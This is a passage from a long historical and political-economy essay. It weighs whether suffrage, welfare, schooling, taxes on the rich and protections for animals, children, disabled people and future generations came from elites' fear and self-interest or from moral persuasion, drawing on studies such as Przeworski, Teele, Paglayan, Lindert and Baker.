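But a revolution in a nearby country spreads ideas as well as fear. When Parisians overthrew their king in 1848, a German prince might have worried about his throne, while a liberal official in his government might have concluded that votes for ordinary men were reasonable. Revolutions also came in waves, such as those of 1830, 1848 and 1917–19, so the many countries in the study were often reacting to the same few events.

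Evidence from Russia complicates the theory further. In 1864, three years after freeing the serfs, the government set up elected district assemblies to manage roads, schools and other local matters. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2018) compared the peasants' share of seats in each district with how often peasants there had rebelled or protested over the previous decade. Peasants received fewer seats where unrest had been more frequent.

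This seems to contradict the idea that unrest wins representation, but it could fit Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that the best-organised groups may not need the vote. The peasants who most needed guaranteed seats would then be those who could rarely organise. However, Dower and colleagues point out that later patterns of redistribution do not fit this explanation. The government may instead have distrusted restless peasants and kept power from them.

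Records of unrest in the 1850s are patchy, so the study also predicted unrest from how common serfdom had been and how religiously divided a district was. This works only if neither factor affected the allocation of seats except through unrest. Serfdom could have affected it in another way, because districts with many serfs also had many noble landowners who wanted the seats for themselves.

Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) has the broadest evidence. He collected voting rules from around the world, from the first representative institutions to recent times, and checked whether unrest came before each extension of the vote. He concluded that poorer men mostly won the vote through unrest, while parties gave it to women to win elections. His data cover far more cases than any study of a single reform, but they give less detail about how each decision was made. He also counted demonstrations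 and strikes together with riots, although the votes of March 1831 suggest that peaceful and violent protest may have different effects.

### Elites who expected to gain

Several rival theories hold that at least part of the elite wanted a larger electorate. Lizzeri and Persico argue that when few people can vote, politicians buy votes with favours, such as jobs and contracts, and neglect public goods such as sewers, which benefit everybody.

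Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town has 100 voters and £100 to spend. A candidate can offer favours worth £1.96 each to 51 voters and defeat a rival who offers a sewer worth £1.50 to every resident. If the town adds another 100 voters, a majority requires 101 votes and the same money provides only £0.99 for each, so the candidate offering the sewer wins. The original voters gain too, because favours had brought them only £1 each on average. They might therefore extend the vote even if they did not fear the newcomers.

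Lizzeri and Persico point out that British industrial towns badly needed clean water and drains, and that patronage declined and local spending on public works grew during the century of reform. But much of the spending on water and drains came decades after 1832. Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2010) also found in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis* that when English and Welsh towns extended the local vote in the later nineteenth century, spending on such works tended to fall at first and rose only when the electorate grew larger still. Middle-class voters paid local taxes, and many wanted to keep them low.

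Ansell and Samuels (2014) argue in *Inequality and Democratization* that the newly rich want democracy most. A factory owner with no political power has more to fear from a government of landowners, who can tax or seize his wealth, than from the poor. They predict that unequal landownership will hold back democracy, because it leaves a strong landed elite in control. They also predict that rising income inequality will often help democracy, because industry is creating new fortunes outside that elite. They report this pattern across countries over nearly two centuries, though it is hard to check for the early decades because few countries kept good income records.

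The vote of March 1831 slightly supports Ansell and Samuels's view. Industrialists made up 7% of the English members who voted for reform (only about 16 men) and 3.4% of those who voted against it (about 8). Ansell and Samuels also give a better explanation than the revolt theory of why the Act gave the vote to shopkeepers and manufacturers but not to the labourers who had rioted. Their account is weaker for later reforms that gave the vote to people with hardly any wealth to protect.

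By 1867 the parties were competing to extend the vote. Benjamin Disraeli, who led a Conservative minority in the Commons, wanted to deny the Liberals the credit for reform. He accepted amendments that went far beyond his original plan, and the new law roughly doubled the electorate. The Conservatives lost the 1868 election, but the expectation of an advantage could still explain why they passed the reform. Crowds had also torn down the railings of Hyde Park in 1866 after the police closed the park to a reform meeting, so Disraeli may have wanted to end the agitation as well as beat the Liberals.

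### Votes for settlers in early America

Most American states required voters to own property or pay taxes when they became independent. Nearly all the states that later joined the Union let white men vote without owning property, and most of the older states had done the same by the 1850s. Engerman and Sokoloff (2005) argue in *The Evolution of Suffrage Institutions in the New World* that the new states had plenty of land but too few people, and that the vote was one way to attract settlers, who would raise land prices and pay taxes. Wisconsin let immigrants vote before they became citizens.

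It is hard to know how many settlers cared. Land was cheap on the frontier, so most white men could expect to own some soon. New states may have given up the property test partly because it would have excluded few of them.

The exclusions in these laws are better evidence that self-interest shaped them, since politicians who spoke of equal rights were evidently willing to withhold those rights from people whose votes they did not want. Nearly all the states that joined the Union between 1820 and the Civil War denied Black men the vote. When New York abolished the property test for white men in 1821, it required Black men to own property worth $250. New Jersey let women with property vote until 1807, when it limited the vote to white men.

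Rhode Island is the closest example of a state extending the vote because of a revolt. In the early 1840s it still required most voters to own land. Reformers led by Thomas Dorr held their own election, declared a rival government and tried to seize the state arsenal in 1842. The revolt failed, but the state then conceded the vote to most native-born men in a new constitution. The constitution also restored the vote to Black men, who had lost it twenty years earlier and had helped the government put down the revolt. Immigrants still had to own property to vote.

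### Women's suffrage

No government gave women the vote out of fear that women would overthrow it. The British suffragettes broke windows, burned empty buildings and planted bombs, but they were too few to threaten a revolution, and their violence may have set back their cause. In 1911 a women's suffrage bill passed its second reading in the Commons by 167 votes. In March 1912, a few weeks after a window-smashing campaign in London, a similar bill lost by 14. Irish members had another reason to oppose it, since they feared that a fight over women's suffrage would delay self-government for Ireland.

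In *Forging the Franchise*, Teele (2018) compares Britain, France and the United States and argues that women won the vote when politicians needed new supporters and a large women's movement could help deliver them. Many British Liberals supported women's suffrage in principle, but their leaders worried that giving the vote to only some women would mainly add wealthy voters who favoured the Conservatives. In 1912 the largest suffrage organisation, which was non-violent, began raising money for Labour candidates, so Liberals who ignored the suffragists risked losing seats.

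French centre-left parties feared that Catholic women would vote for the right. Some French suffragists shared this fear and hesitated to build a mass movement. In the United States, women could vote on equal terms with men in eleven states by the end of 1914, all west of the Mississippi. Teele attributes this to closer competition between parties in the West and to strong local campaigns.

Her theory explains why politicians who believed in equality might still delay giving women the vote. It is harder to use for forecasting, because we often have to infer from politicians' actions how they expected women to vote. Movements also grow when success looks likely, so politicians' growing willingness to act may partly explain why a campaign is strong.

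The world wars had less direct effect on women's suffrage than people often suppose. Britain and Germany gave women the vote in 1918, and President Woodrow Wilson asked the Senate to approve women's suffrage as a war measure. But New Zealand, Australia, Finland and Norway had given women the vote before 1914, and the neutral Netherlands and Sweden did so soon after the war. In France, where women had filled the munitions factories, the lower house voted for women's suffrage in 1919, but the Senate rejected it in 1922 and women did not get the vote until 1944.

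The First World War helped British women gain the vote mainly because Parliament had to rewrite the voting rules for soldiers who had lost their right to vote by being away from home. The main parties were also governing together, which made it easier to agree on who would gain the vote. The change was not simply a reward for women's war work, since the 1918 law gave the vote only to women over 30 who met a property test themselves or through their husbands. This excluded many of the young women who had made shells.

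### Where moral arguments mattered

The men who decided whether women could vote had daughters, wives and mothers who could influence them. In August 1920 the American amendment on women's suffrage needed ratification by one more state, and the Tennessee House was nearly evenly divided. Harry Burn, its youngest member, had been expected to vote no, but his mother wrote urging him to support the amendment. He changed sides, and it passed. He explained afterwards that he believed in suffrage as a right, that a mother's advice was safest for her boy to follow, and that he wanted his party to have the credit.

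Moral arguments also affected who responded to fear of revolution. In an earlier study of the 1831 votes, *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, Aidt and Franck found that the threat of revolution may have won over reluctant Whigs but did not weaken Tory opposition, even though Tories had at least as much property to lose. Perhaps only people who already found reform acceptable would choose it over force.

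Peaceful protest may change minds, but it can also be a threat. A meeting in Warwickshire in May 1830 drew more than 100,000 people. A member of Parliament who heard about it might have decided that reform was just, that many of his constituents wanted it, or that so many organised people would be dangerous if Parliament refused them. In May 1832 reformers urged people to exchange their banknotes for gold, which put pressure on the Bank of England without violence.

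*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compared campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to change a government or win independence. Of the mostly peaceful campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that peaceful campaigns succeed more often largely because more people join them and because soldiers and officials change sides. Those soldiers and officials may be persuaded that the protesters are right, but once they stop obeying the ruler, he loses power whatever he believes.

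### Telling fear from persuasion

If large crowds frightened members of Parliament into extending the vote, protests about wages or the price of bread should have worked almost as well as protests about reform. If the arguments for reform persuaded them, only protests about reform should have mattered. In the 2019 study, an extra 10,000 people at peaceful protests of any kind raised the chance of a yes vote by 1.6 percentage points, and an extra 10,000 at reform protests raised it by 2.5. That difference is too small to rule out chance, and the first figure includes reform protests. Comparing reform protests only with protests about other subjects would be more useful.

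Elites' other actions can also help test their motives. A member of Parliament who feared revolution might vote for both reform and more troops, since either could prevent one. A member who had come to sympathise with the protesters should have been less willing to use force against them. The Whigs offered reform to the middle class while transporting hundreds of rioting labourers to Australia. They may have believed in their reform, but they showed little sympathy for the labourers.

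If an elite takes the vote back once the danger has passed, as France's did in 1850, it probably extended the vote out of fear. But a lasting reform is good evidence of persuasion only if the old elite could have reversed it.

Switzerland is the closest example of persuasion alone extending the vote. Swiss men decided in national referendums whether women could vote in federal elections. About two-thirds voted no in 1959, and about two-thirds voted yes in 1971. Women had not threatened revolt in between, and the secret ballot gave each man little to gain from pretending to agree. Some men may still have voted yes more from embarrassment than conviction. By then almost every other European country let women vote, and the government's plan to join the European human rights convention without granting women's suffrage had caused protests in 1969. Surveys asking the same men for their reasons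 before and after the change could have shown how many had come to think the old rule unjust.

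## Why states took up schooling, welfare and labour protection

Giving people freedom or the vote costs a government little money, but schools, pensions and sick pay cost money every year. Many governments nonetheless began to spend on ordinary people during the nineteenth century, some before those people had any say in elections.

### Bismarck's insurance laws

Germany created the first national system of social insurance under Chancellor Otto von Bismarck. It introduced sickness insurance for industrial workers in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and old-age and disability pensions in 1889. A sick worker could receive medical care and at least half the local wage for up to 13 weeks. Workers paid two thirds of the contributions for sickness insurance and employers paid one third.

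Bismarck was trying to destroy the socialist party at the same time. An 1878 law prohibited most activities of the party and the trade unions, and within a year the authorities had banned more than 200 associations and 400 publications. *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists* (Kersting, 2025) quotes his hope of creating "a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed".

In his *Reichstag Speech on the Law for Workers' Compensation* of 15 March 1884, Bismarck called better conditions for workers the "complement to the Socialist Law". He said it would be unjust to stop workers from defending themselves and then offer them no help, and that every state has a duty to care for its helpless citizens. He may have believed this, but he also needed the votes of the Catholic Centre party, which had long favoured social reform. On another occasion he told parliament that without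 the fear of social democracy, even the modest progress made so far would not exist. That remark is better evidence of his motives because it credited his opponents, who quoted it in their election campaigns.

Bismarck's record on factory safety also counts against moral conviction as his main motive. Horn and Kevins note in *Problem Pressure and Social Policy Innovation* that he opposed strict safety rules like those in England and Switzerland. If he had mainly wanted to spare workers from injury, he would have tried to prevent accidents as well as compensate workers for them.

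Historians broadly accept that Bismarck used repression and insurance together to weaken the socialists, an account Kersting calls "relatively uncontested" in *The political economy of social identity in 19th century Germany*. But Horn and Kevins argue that this account does not explain why so many other people supported the insurance laws. Workers who moved to a new town often lost the benefits they had earned in their old local insurance funds, and some funds paid for strikes. Employers worried that parliament would make them liable for more accidents, and many thought insurance would be cheaper. Thomas Paster adds that the main industrial association supported the reforms while refusing to cooperate with organised labour. The sickness law passed by 216 votes to 99, but the pension law, which employers wanted less, passed by only 185 to 165.

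The insurance did not win workers away from the socialists. About 35% of blue-collar workers already had sickness insurance before the reform, through their guild, firm or town, so Kersting could compare constituencies where many workers gained insurance for the first time with those where few did. Over seven elections from 1874 to 1890, the socialist vote grew more where more workers were newly insured. A typical difference in new coverage went with an additional rise in the socialist vote equal to about 80% of the party's average gain between the elections just before and just after the reform. By 1890 the socialists had more votes than any other party.

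Kersting thinks workers credited the party that had frightened the government into acting, and the head of police reported much the same at the time. But the party also became more moderate. Its members of parliament had voted against all three laws, but by 1914, according to *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008), tens of thousands of workers and social democrats held posts in the insurance funds and other welfare institutions. The reform failed to win Bismarck votes, but it may have helped if he wanted to prevent a revolution.

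Germany is only partly an example of welfare without democracy, though it is often cited as one. Adult men could elect the Reichstag, and the government needed its consent to pass laws, but voters could not dismiss the chancellor, who answered to the emperor. Bismarck was therefore competing for workers' votes as well as trying to keep them from revolting, and it is hard to tell how much he would have offered if they had not been able to vote.

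### Did schools teach skills or obedience?

Employers could have wanted schools because educated workers made them more profit. Galor and Moav (2006), in *Das Human-Kapital*, argue that as factories acquired more advanced machinery, owners earned more from it if their workers were educated. Owners gained more from teaching many people a little than a few people a lot, because each extra year of schooling adds less than the one before. Poor parents could not borrow to pay for school, and an employer had little reason to pay, since a worker he had educated could leave for a competitor. James Kitson, a Leeds iron-master, complained of this to a parliamentary committee in 1867–8. Employers therefore wanted the state to pay, even if they bore much of the tax.

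The timing in England partly supports this. The share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11% in 1855 to 25% in 1870 and 74% in 1900. Parliament passed the main law on elementary schools in 1870, fourteen years before working men became the majority of voters in most industrial counties. W. E. Forster, the minister responsible, told the Commons that Britain's industrial prosperity depended on elementary education. But in the same speech he said that Parliament had given working men political power and must not wait to educate them. Members may therefore have wanted schools because they were nervous about the men they had given the vote in 1867.

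Galor and Moav tested their theory on a later law, the Education Act of 1902, which created state secondary schools. They chose it because Parliament had passed earlier education acts by voice, leaving no record of how each member voted on the final bill. They compared the votes of 455 members with the share of workers in each member's county employed in skill-intensive industries. If employers wanted education, members from counties with a larger share of these workers should have been more likely to support the Act.

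They were, but the link is much weaker once the comparison allows for religion and party. The estimated effect of skilled industry is 5.73 when the comparison allows only for county income. (These estimates have no simple unit, but they can be roughly compared with each other.) It falls to 4.18 after allowing for the county's share of Dissenters, who objected to the Act because it gave the Church of England a role in state education. It falls to 2.62 after allowing for the member's party, and is then statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

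Party mattered far more. Conservatives and their Unionist allies cast 198 votes for the Act and 3 against, while Liberals cast 19 for and 98 against. Galor and Moav point out that counties with skilled industry were more likely to elect Conservatives, so employers' interests may have influenced the vote through the party, though the Conservatives had won the last election, in 1900, largely on the Boer War.

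The bigger problem is that nearly all English children already went to elementary school by 1902, so a vote on secondary schools cannot explain why states first taught the poor to read. Galor and Moav accept that religion, social control and military efficiency lay behind many of the earliest school systems, and claim only that industry became the main reason later. Even that claim depends on industry needing educated workers. De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf note that evidence from nineteenth-century France supports this, but that earlier research on England found that machines mainly replaced skilled workers.

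The political scientist Agustina Paglayan thinks rulers built primary schools mainly to teach obedience. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), she argues that mass violence makes elites worry about the morals of the poor and doubt that force or concessions alone will keep order, so they use schools to shape children before they are old enough to rebel. She found that governments in Europe and Latin America did expand primary schooling after internal conflict. Her data run from 1828 to 2015, according to The UCSD Guardian's *UCSD Research Argues Mass Education Was Founded to Indoctrinate Students* (2022). In both regions, most children were in primary school before their country became democratic, so politicians were not simply courting parents' votes.

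What rulers wanted children to learn is stronger evidence than the timing. Econlib's *Obedience School*, a review of Paglayan's later book, reports that the Prussian king worried that educated peasants would leave for the cities. His advisers proposed separate lessons for rural schools that would be useless for getting a city job, whereas an employer who wanted skilled workers would have asked for lessons that prepared children for such jobs.

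However, a civil war changes more than a ruler's fear of the poor. The winning side may have wanted schools all along but been unable to build them until it beat its opponents, or the government may have come out of the war better at collecting taxes. Paglayan's theory also explains little about England, which built its national system without any recent civil war. In the United States, as Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out, almost all white men could vote before the campaign for public schools began in the 1830s. The American Civil War did not lead to a centralised school system either. Southern states did set up schools after it, but under pressure from Black citizens who had just gained the vote.

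The two theories may therefore describe different periods and places. Paglayan's theory explains Prussia better, and Galor and Moav's explains why industrial countries later built technical and secondary schools. In both theories, rulers educate children for reasons other than the children's own good.

### Soldiers and taxes on the rich

States also had to decide who would pay for their growing budgets. In the twentieth century several governments taxed the highest incomes at rates that would have seemed absurd in 1900. Scheve and Stasavage, in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, explain this by what they call a compensatory argument, which holds that if the state gives the rich an advantage, or demands a sacrifice from others that the rich escape, it is fair to tax the rich more heavily in compensation. The simplest remedy is usually to remove the advantage, but the state cannot do so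 in a mass war, because it needs millions of young men to fight while older and richer men stay at home, some of them profiting from war contracts.

The 2015 presentation *Taxing the Rich* gives an example from 1914. David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, said that when millions were volunteering to risk their lives, men who could not volunteer would not "grudge a fair share of their possessions". Others later called for a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of labour.

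In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage examined several possible causes of top tax rates across countries over about two centuries. According to EuropeNow's review, they found little sign that democracy or rising inequality had produced high taxes on the rich. According to the Cato Institute's review, mass mobilisation was the only factor they found that pushed top rates above 50%, but the reviewer criticises them for not defining more clearly what they were trying to explain. A top rate can be a poor guide to what the rich pay, since it may apply to very few people, and they may find ways to avoid it.

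This explanation combines leverage with moral conviction. Soldiers had leverage because the state could not win without them. But they could have used it to demand higher pay instead, and many supporters of the taxes were not soldiers. The fairness argument gave civilians a reason to support taxing the rich. The rich also found the argument hard to reject in public, as Singer's theory would predict.

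Dorr and Shin (2021), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue that the rich resisted higher taxes because they expected the war to destroy some of their wealth. Mass war raised their taxes only where they lacked the economic resources to block the increase. On this view, the argument about fairness was not enough by itself to raise taxes on the rich.

High taxes on the rich sometimes outlasted the need for soldiers. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 but still taxed the highest earnings at 83% in the late 1970s. If soldiers' leverage had been the only cause, the rates should have fallen sooner. Scheve and Stasavage think the argument for these taxes weakened gradually as people forgot the wars. They also limit the argument to wars in which much of the population has to fight. In a passage quoted by Michigan Radio, they say that fewer people have a reason to demand equal sacrifice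 when only a small and mostly poorer part of the population fights.

### Why workers supported bans on child labour

Doepke and Zilibotti (2005), in *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation*, attribute laws against child labour to the interests of adult workers rather than to growing concern for children. Children who work in mills compete with unskilled adults and keep the adults' wages down. A ban would raise those wages, but families whose children work would lose the children's earnings.

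Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unskilled man earns £10 and a ban on child labour would raise his wage to £12. If his children earn £4 between them, the ban cuts the family's income from £14 to £12, so he opposes it. If his children go to school instead, the ban raises it from £10 to £12, so he supports the ban. Employers oppose the ban because it makes labour more expensive.

Workers' support for a ban on child labour therefore depends on how many of them already send their children to school. When new technology makes education more valuable, parents have fewer children and keep them in school longer, so more workers gain from a ban. This explains why, as Doepke and Zilibotti observe, governments tend to prohibit child labour when it is already declining. Poor countries can go without a ban for generations because parents who expect their children to work have large families, come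 to depend on the children's wages, and so vote to keep child labour legal.

The theory also implies that foreign campaigners can weaken local support for a ban on child labour. If a boycott drives children out of export factories and onto family farms, the children stop competing with adult workers, who then have less reason to want a ban. Doepke and Zilibotti therefore doubt that trade sanctions push poor countries towards ending child labour.

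The British record fits these explanations only in part. Parliament restricted children's work in textile mills in 1833, when few workers had the vote and decades before British families became much smaller. Adult mill workers did campaign for shorter hours, but they needed allies in Parliament who had nothing to gain from higher wages. Galor and Moav agree that unions campaigned for such laws more than factory owners did, and suggest that the unions succeeded only because employers had come to oppose the laws less.

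### How much followed from the votes of the poor

The economic historian Peter Lindert has done the most to measure whether voting by the poor led to welfare spending. Lindert (2009) defines social transfers as tax-funded spending on poor relief, support for the unemployed, public pensions and health. The definition excludes the pensions of soldiers and officials, which are payment for their work.

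*Growing Public* attributes the rise of social transfers since 1880 largely to democratisation. It also gives important roles to ageing populations, contact with the world economy, rising incomes, and how closely middle-income voters identified with the poor. That identification matters because the poor are rarely a majority on their own. A clerk who thinks he could lose his job has a reason to vote for unemployment pay, while one who looks down on the unemployed may vote against it.

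Britain's old system of poor relief shows that the interests of voters can also work against the poor, who did not benefit from a wider franchise until it included them. Relief was generous by the standards of the time from 1782 to 1834, before any labourer receiving it could vote. Large farmers had a reason to support it because relief in winter kept labourers in the village until the harvest, and other local taxpayers bore part of the cost. Parliament cut relief sharply in 1834, two years after the Reform Act had given more votes to the urban middle class, who paid for relief but were unlikely to need it. *Growing Public* concludes that both the generosity and the cuts fit the self-interest of those with political influence.

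Lindert's figures are better for later years. In *Explaining the Rise of Social Transfers, 1880–1930*, he says that this half-century is the first with consistent numbers for over twenty countries (Lindert, 2010). But countries that gave more people the vote usually also had growing incomes and ageing populations, and with so few countries it is difficult to separate the effects of these changes.

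Lindert's conclusion seems to conflict with Scheve and Stasavage's finding that democracy did little to raise taxes on the rich. The two are compatible if voters who wanted pensions and health care paid for much of them through their own taxes and contributions. The rich would then lose less from democracy than Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes. Lindert also thinks that European welfare states have reduced inequality without lowering national output, although rich taxpayers may still lose even if the country as a whole does not.

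### Benefits based on need and on votes

Some benefits in these cases are need-based, provided because the elite wants healthy workers, capable soldiers or obedient subjects, while others are vote-based, provided because politicians expect to lose office without them. Many are partly both, but some oil states pay for generous welfare without much need for their citizens' work or votes.

One way to tell apart the possible motives for these policies is to check whether a benefit reaches people who can no longer work or fight. Another is to check whether governments that did not face elections also provided it.

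| Benefit | Need for workers, soldiers or obedience | Part played by votes |
|---|---|---|
| Prussian village schools, eighteenth century | Strong | None |
| British poor relief before 1834 | Farmers wanted labourers for the harvest | Recipients had none |
| German sickness insurance, 1883 | Employers and the state wanted order and predictable costs | Parties competed for workers |
| British school meals, 1906 | The army had rejected many unfit recruits in the Boer War | A Labour member proposed the law |
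| British old-age pensions, 1908 | Little, since recipients were over 70 | Strong |
| High taxes on the rich, from 1914 | Mass armies | Voters accepted the fairness argument |

The German pension of 1889 shows that the first test is not enough on its own. It also went to people over 70, but Bismarck hoped the prospect of a pension would make younger workers loyal to the state. The British pension of 1908 is a clearer example of a benefit introduced to win votes, because general taxation funded it and the Liberals who introduced it were competing with the new Labour party for working men's votes.

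The decades after 1980 allow a rough comparison of the two kinds. Rich countries no longer expected to send millions of conscripts to war, and many of them cut their top tax rates steeply. Social transfers stopped growing as a share of national income but did not fall, even though Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had campaigned against high public spending. Pensioners had little to offer an army or an employer, but there were more of them every year and they could vote. Other causes also played a part, such as the growing ease of moving money abroad, which made the rich harder to tax. And where elites had extended the vote because they feared revolt or needed soldiers, the protection that pensioners got from voting also began with some group's usefulness or power to disrupt.

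## What happened to groups that could neither resist nor bargain

Farm animals, small children, people with severe intellectual disabilities and people not yet born cannot vote, strike or revolt, and they have almost nothing to trade for better treatment. Any protection they have gained at other people's expense is therefore the clearest evidence that moral conviction can cause moral progress. Protection for pensioners is weaker evidence, because they can vote out a government that cuts their pensions.

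That evidence is weaker if someone else gains from the same protection. A ban on dogfights protects the dogs, but it also benefits neighbours who dislike the noise. So for each group, we need to know what people gave up to protect it, who those people were, and whether anyone with power also gained.

### Animals

Britain's 1822 law against cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep still let owners work the animals hard and eat them. Its sponsor, Richard Martin, was a major Irish landowner who liked to hunt and shoot, and Sentient Media points out that his Act left hunted animals and birds unprotected. Martin was sincere, and two years later he helped found the society that became the RSPCA, together with William Wilberforce, who had led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade.

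In 1835 Parliament banned bull-baiting, dogfighting and cockfighting but not fox-hunting. By then, according to History Today's *A Donkey's Day in Court*, the gentry increasingly dominated hunting and shooting, while baiting and cockfighting had become pastimes of the urban working class. Members of Parliament were therefore mostly banning other people's pastimes, though cockfighting still had some upper-class followers. The Statutes Project's text of the *Cruelty to Animals Act* also gives reasons for the ban unrelated to animals, namely that fighting pits annoyed the neighbourhood and tended to "demoralize" the people who went to them.

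American courts reasoned in much the same way. Wolfson (1996), in *Beyond the Law*, cites a nineteenth-century Massachusetts ruling that cruelty to animals was an offence against public morals, not against the animals' rights. He adds that many judges were uneasy about a criminal law based only on animals' welfare, so some reformers may have appealed to public morals because courts would accept that argument.

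These laws became a threat to business when farmers began to keep animals indoors in large numbers. Wolfson found that 28 states exempted customary farming practices from their cruelty laws by 1996, and that 17 states had amended their laws in this way in the previous ten years. The total had reached 37 by 2022, according to the Animal Welfare Institute's *Legal Protections for Animals on Farms*. In those states a farmer can legally castrate a piglet without anaesthetic, although someone who does the same to a dog can face prosecution. No federal law governs how farmers treat animals on the farm. Wolfson infers that legislatures added the exemptions because some of the new methods might have been illegal without them. If he is right, legislators withdrew a protection once it became expensive, and the animals could do nothing to stop them.

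Farmers and fishers now kill far more animals than when the first cruelty laws passed. The latest count in Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* is 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, nearly eleven per person. That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) reports estimates that 99% of American livestock and about 74% of the world's land livestock live on factory farms, though the global figure is very uncertain. The growth in slaughter shows how little people's concern for animals has limited a profitable industry, though it does not prove that people care less, since there are more people and they can afford more meat.

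Reformers have done better where the industry is small. In 2007 Oregon became the first state whose legislature restricted gestation crates, which are too narrow for a pregnant pig to turn around in. The state had only about 4,000 breeding sows. In Iowa, the leading pork state, customary practice is still the legal standard for the treatment of livestock. The European Union is an exception. It banned bare cages for laying hens from 2012, even though its large egg industry had to replace its equipment.

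### Children

Rome made infanticide a crime in 374, but for most of history the law left parents free to beat or neglect their children. Britain passed its first general law against cruelty to children in 1889, 67 years after its law against cruelty to cattle. In New York, philanthropists who had helped found a society for protecting animals set up one for children in 1874. Within months the new society was working with the police to prosecute abusers, and new laws followed within a few years.

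No industry depended on cruelty to children, and protecting them took from violent parents only a power that few people would defend in public. Many reformers also expected neglected children to become criminals, so respectable citizens could hope for safer streets. The same children were as powerless against employers as against their parents, yet lasting federal limits on child labour did not come until the 1930s. That difference is good evidence that financial interests slowed reform.

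Protecting children from abuse later became expensive. In 1962 American doctors described battered-child syndrome, and within about five years every state had a law on reporting suspected abuse. These laws seemed cheap at first, but reports rose from about 60,000 in 1974 to over a million in 1980, and states had to pay people to investigate them. Legislators did not respond by exempting customary forms of abuse, as they did for farm animals. Most voters have children or remember their own childhood, and nobody was making money from child abuse. Moral conviction was evidently strong enough to keep the laws even though they cost more than their supporters had expected.

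### People with severe disabilities

People with physical disabilities have often campaigned for themselves. In 1977 activists occupied a federal building in San Francisco for nearly a month until the government issued rules against discrimination. People with severe intellectual disabilities can rarely campaign for themselves, and for much of the twentieth century governments treated them as a burden. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded", and the Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1927.

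Nazi Germany went much further and gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill patients in 1940 and 1941. Its officials calculated that this would save the state more than 885 million marks over ten years. In August 1941 a Catholic bishop, Clemens von Galen, condemned the killings in a sermon. Hitler stopped the gassing later that month, probably to avoid unrest during the war, but staff kept killing patients by starvation and overdose. The patients had no leverage, but their relatives and fellow Catholics had some and used it because they thought the killings were wrong.

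Schooling is the clearest case of a protection for disabled people that has a large and lasting cost. In 1975 more than a million disabled American children were still shut out of public schools. Congress gave all disabled children a right to education by 404 votes to 7 in the House and 87 to 7 in the Senate. It also set a target for the federal government to contribute, for each disabled child, up to 40% of the average cost of educating a pupil. In most years the federal government has paid less than half of that, and states and school districts have had to pay the rest.

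Here too, people with power stood to gain. Parents' associations had sued Pennsylvania in 1971 to get disabled children into school, and parents could vote. Any taxpayer might have a disabled child one day, so supporting the law was partly insurance. But most taxpayers could expect to pay more than they would receive, and the obligation has lasted for half a century. The law is therefore stronger evidence of moral conviction than the early laws on animals are.

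### Future generations

People not yet born have no relatives to vote for them except living people who care about their own descendants. Many environmental laws help them, but these laws usually protect living people too. The American environmental rules of the early 1970s mainly limited pollutants that were already making people ill. When governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, voters were worried about skin cancer, and the largest manufacturer, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes.

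Climate change is a harder test because cutting emissions costs more now and much of the benefit comes later. In 1997 the US Senate resolved, 95 to 0, not to approve any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to ratify it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 won far wider support by letting each government choose its own target.

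Climate policy has still reduced expected warming. In 2020, Baker cited an estimate that existing policies would lead to about 1.5°C less warming by 2100 than no action would. But cleaner energy also reduces air pollution, and many people now alive expect to suffer from a hotter climate themselves, so we can't infer from this reduction how much anyone would give up for the unborn alone.

The early rules on genetic engineering protected future generations almost by accident. In a 1974 letter, eleven biologists called for a pause in experiments that might create dangerous microbes. The next year, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and proposed safety rules, which became the basis for official guidelines. They accepted some delay to their research and in return helped write the rules they would work under. Baker notes that neither the letter nor the conference's summary mentioned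 future generations. Stricter control of biological weapons has failed where it threatened business. The 1972 treaty banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. In 2001 the United States blocked a plan to add inspections, arguing that they would mainly hurt legitimate users such as drug companies.

A few countries have tried to give future people a representative. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse after one term. Hungary filled a similar post in 2008 and reduced the post's powers a few years later. Future people had no way to punish either parliament for these decisions.

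One advocate for future generations who works on policy drew a more hopeful lesson from Baker's research. Governments can rarely plan more than 30 years ahead, and the advocate guessed that planning well over that period, only for people now alive, would deliver about 95% of the further policies that future generations need. Baker mostly agreed, but pointed out that people now alive might tolerate a 1% risk of human extinction a century from now because they will be dead by then. That risk would matter far more to anyone who also counted the people who would never be born.

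### Will the moral circle keep growing?

Baker thinks past progress gives little reason to expect that groups without influence will be included. In his model, four factors favour including a group: its own resistance, its value as an ally, foreign pressure and inclusive values. A group without influence cannot resist or offer anyone an alliance, and foreign pressure on its behalf is weaker because foreign governments cannot recruit it or help it to rebel. The factors against inclusion, such as profit from exploitation, are as strong as ever. If slaves and workers gained their rights largely through pressure, we can infer little from their success about the prospects of chickens or people born in 2200.

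He also observed that reform came quickly where it threatened no wealthy interest. His examples are the end of slavery in New England, the first mental hospitals and the first American laws against cruelty to children. These reforms often came within months or years of the first organised support, while emancipation and democracy often took generations where the rich had much to lose.

However, Baker counts the time from when people begin to organise. Parents had been beating children for thousands of years before anyone founded a society to stop them, although no industry opposed reform. A reform's low cost helps a campaign to win, but does not guarantee that anyone will start one.

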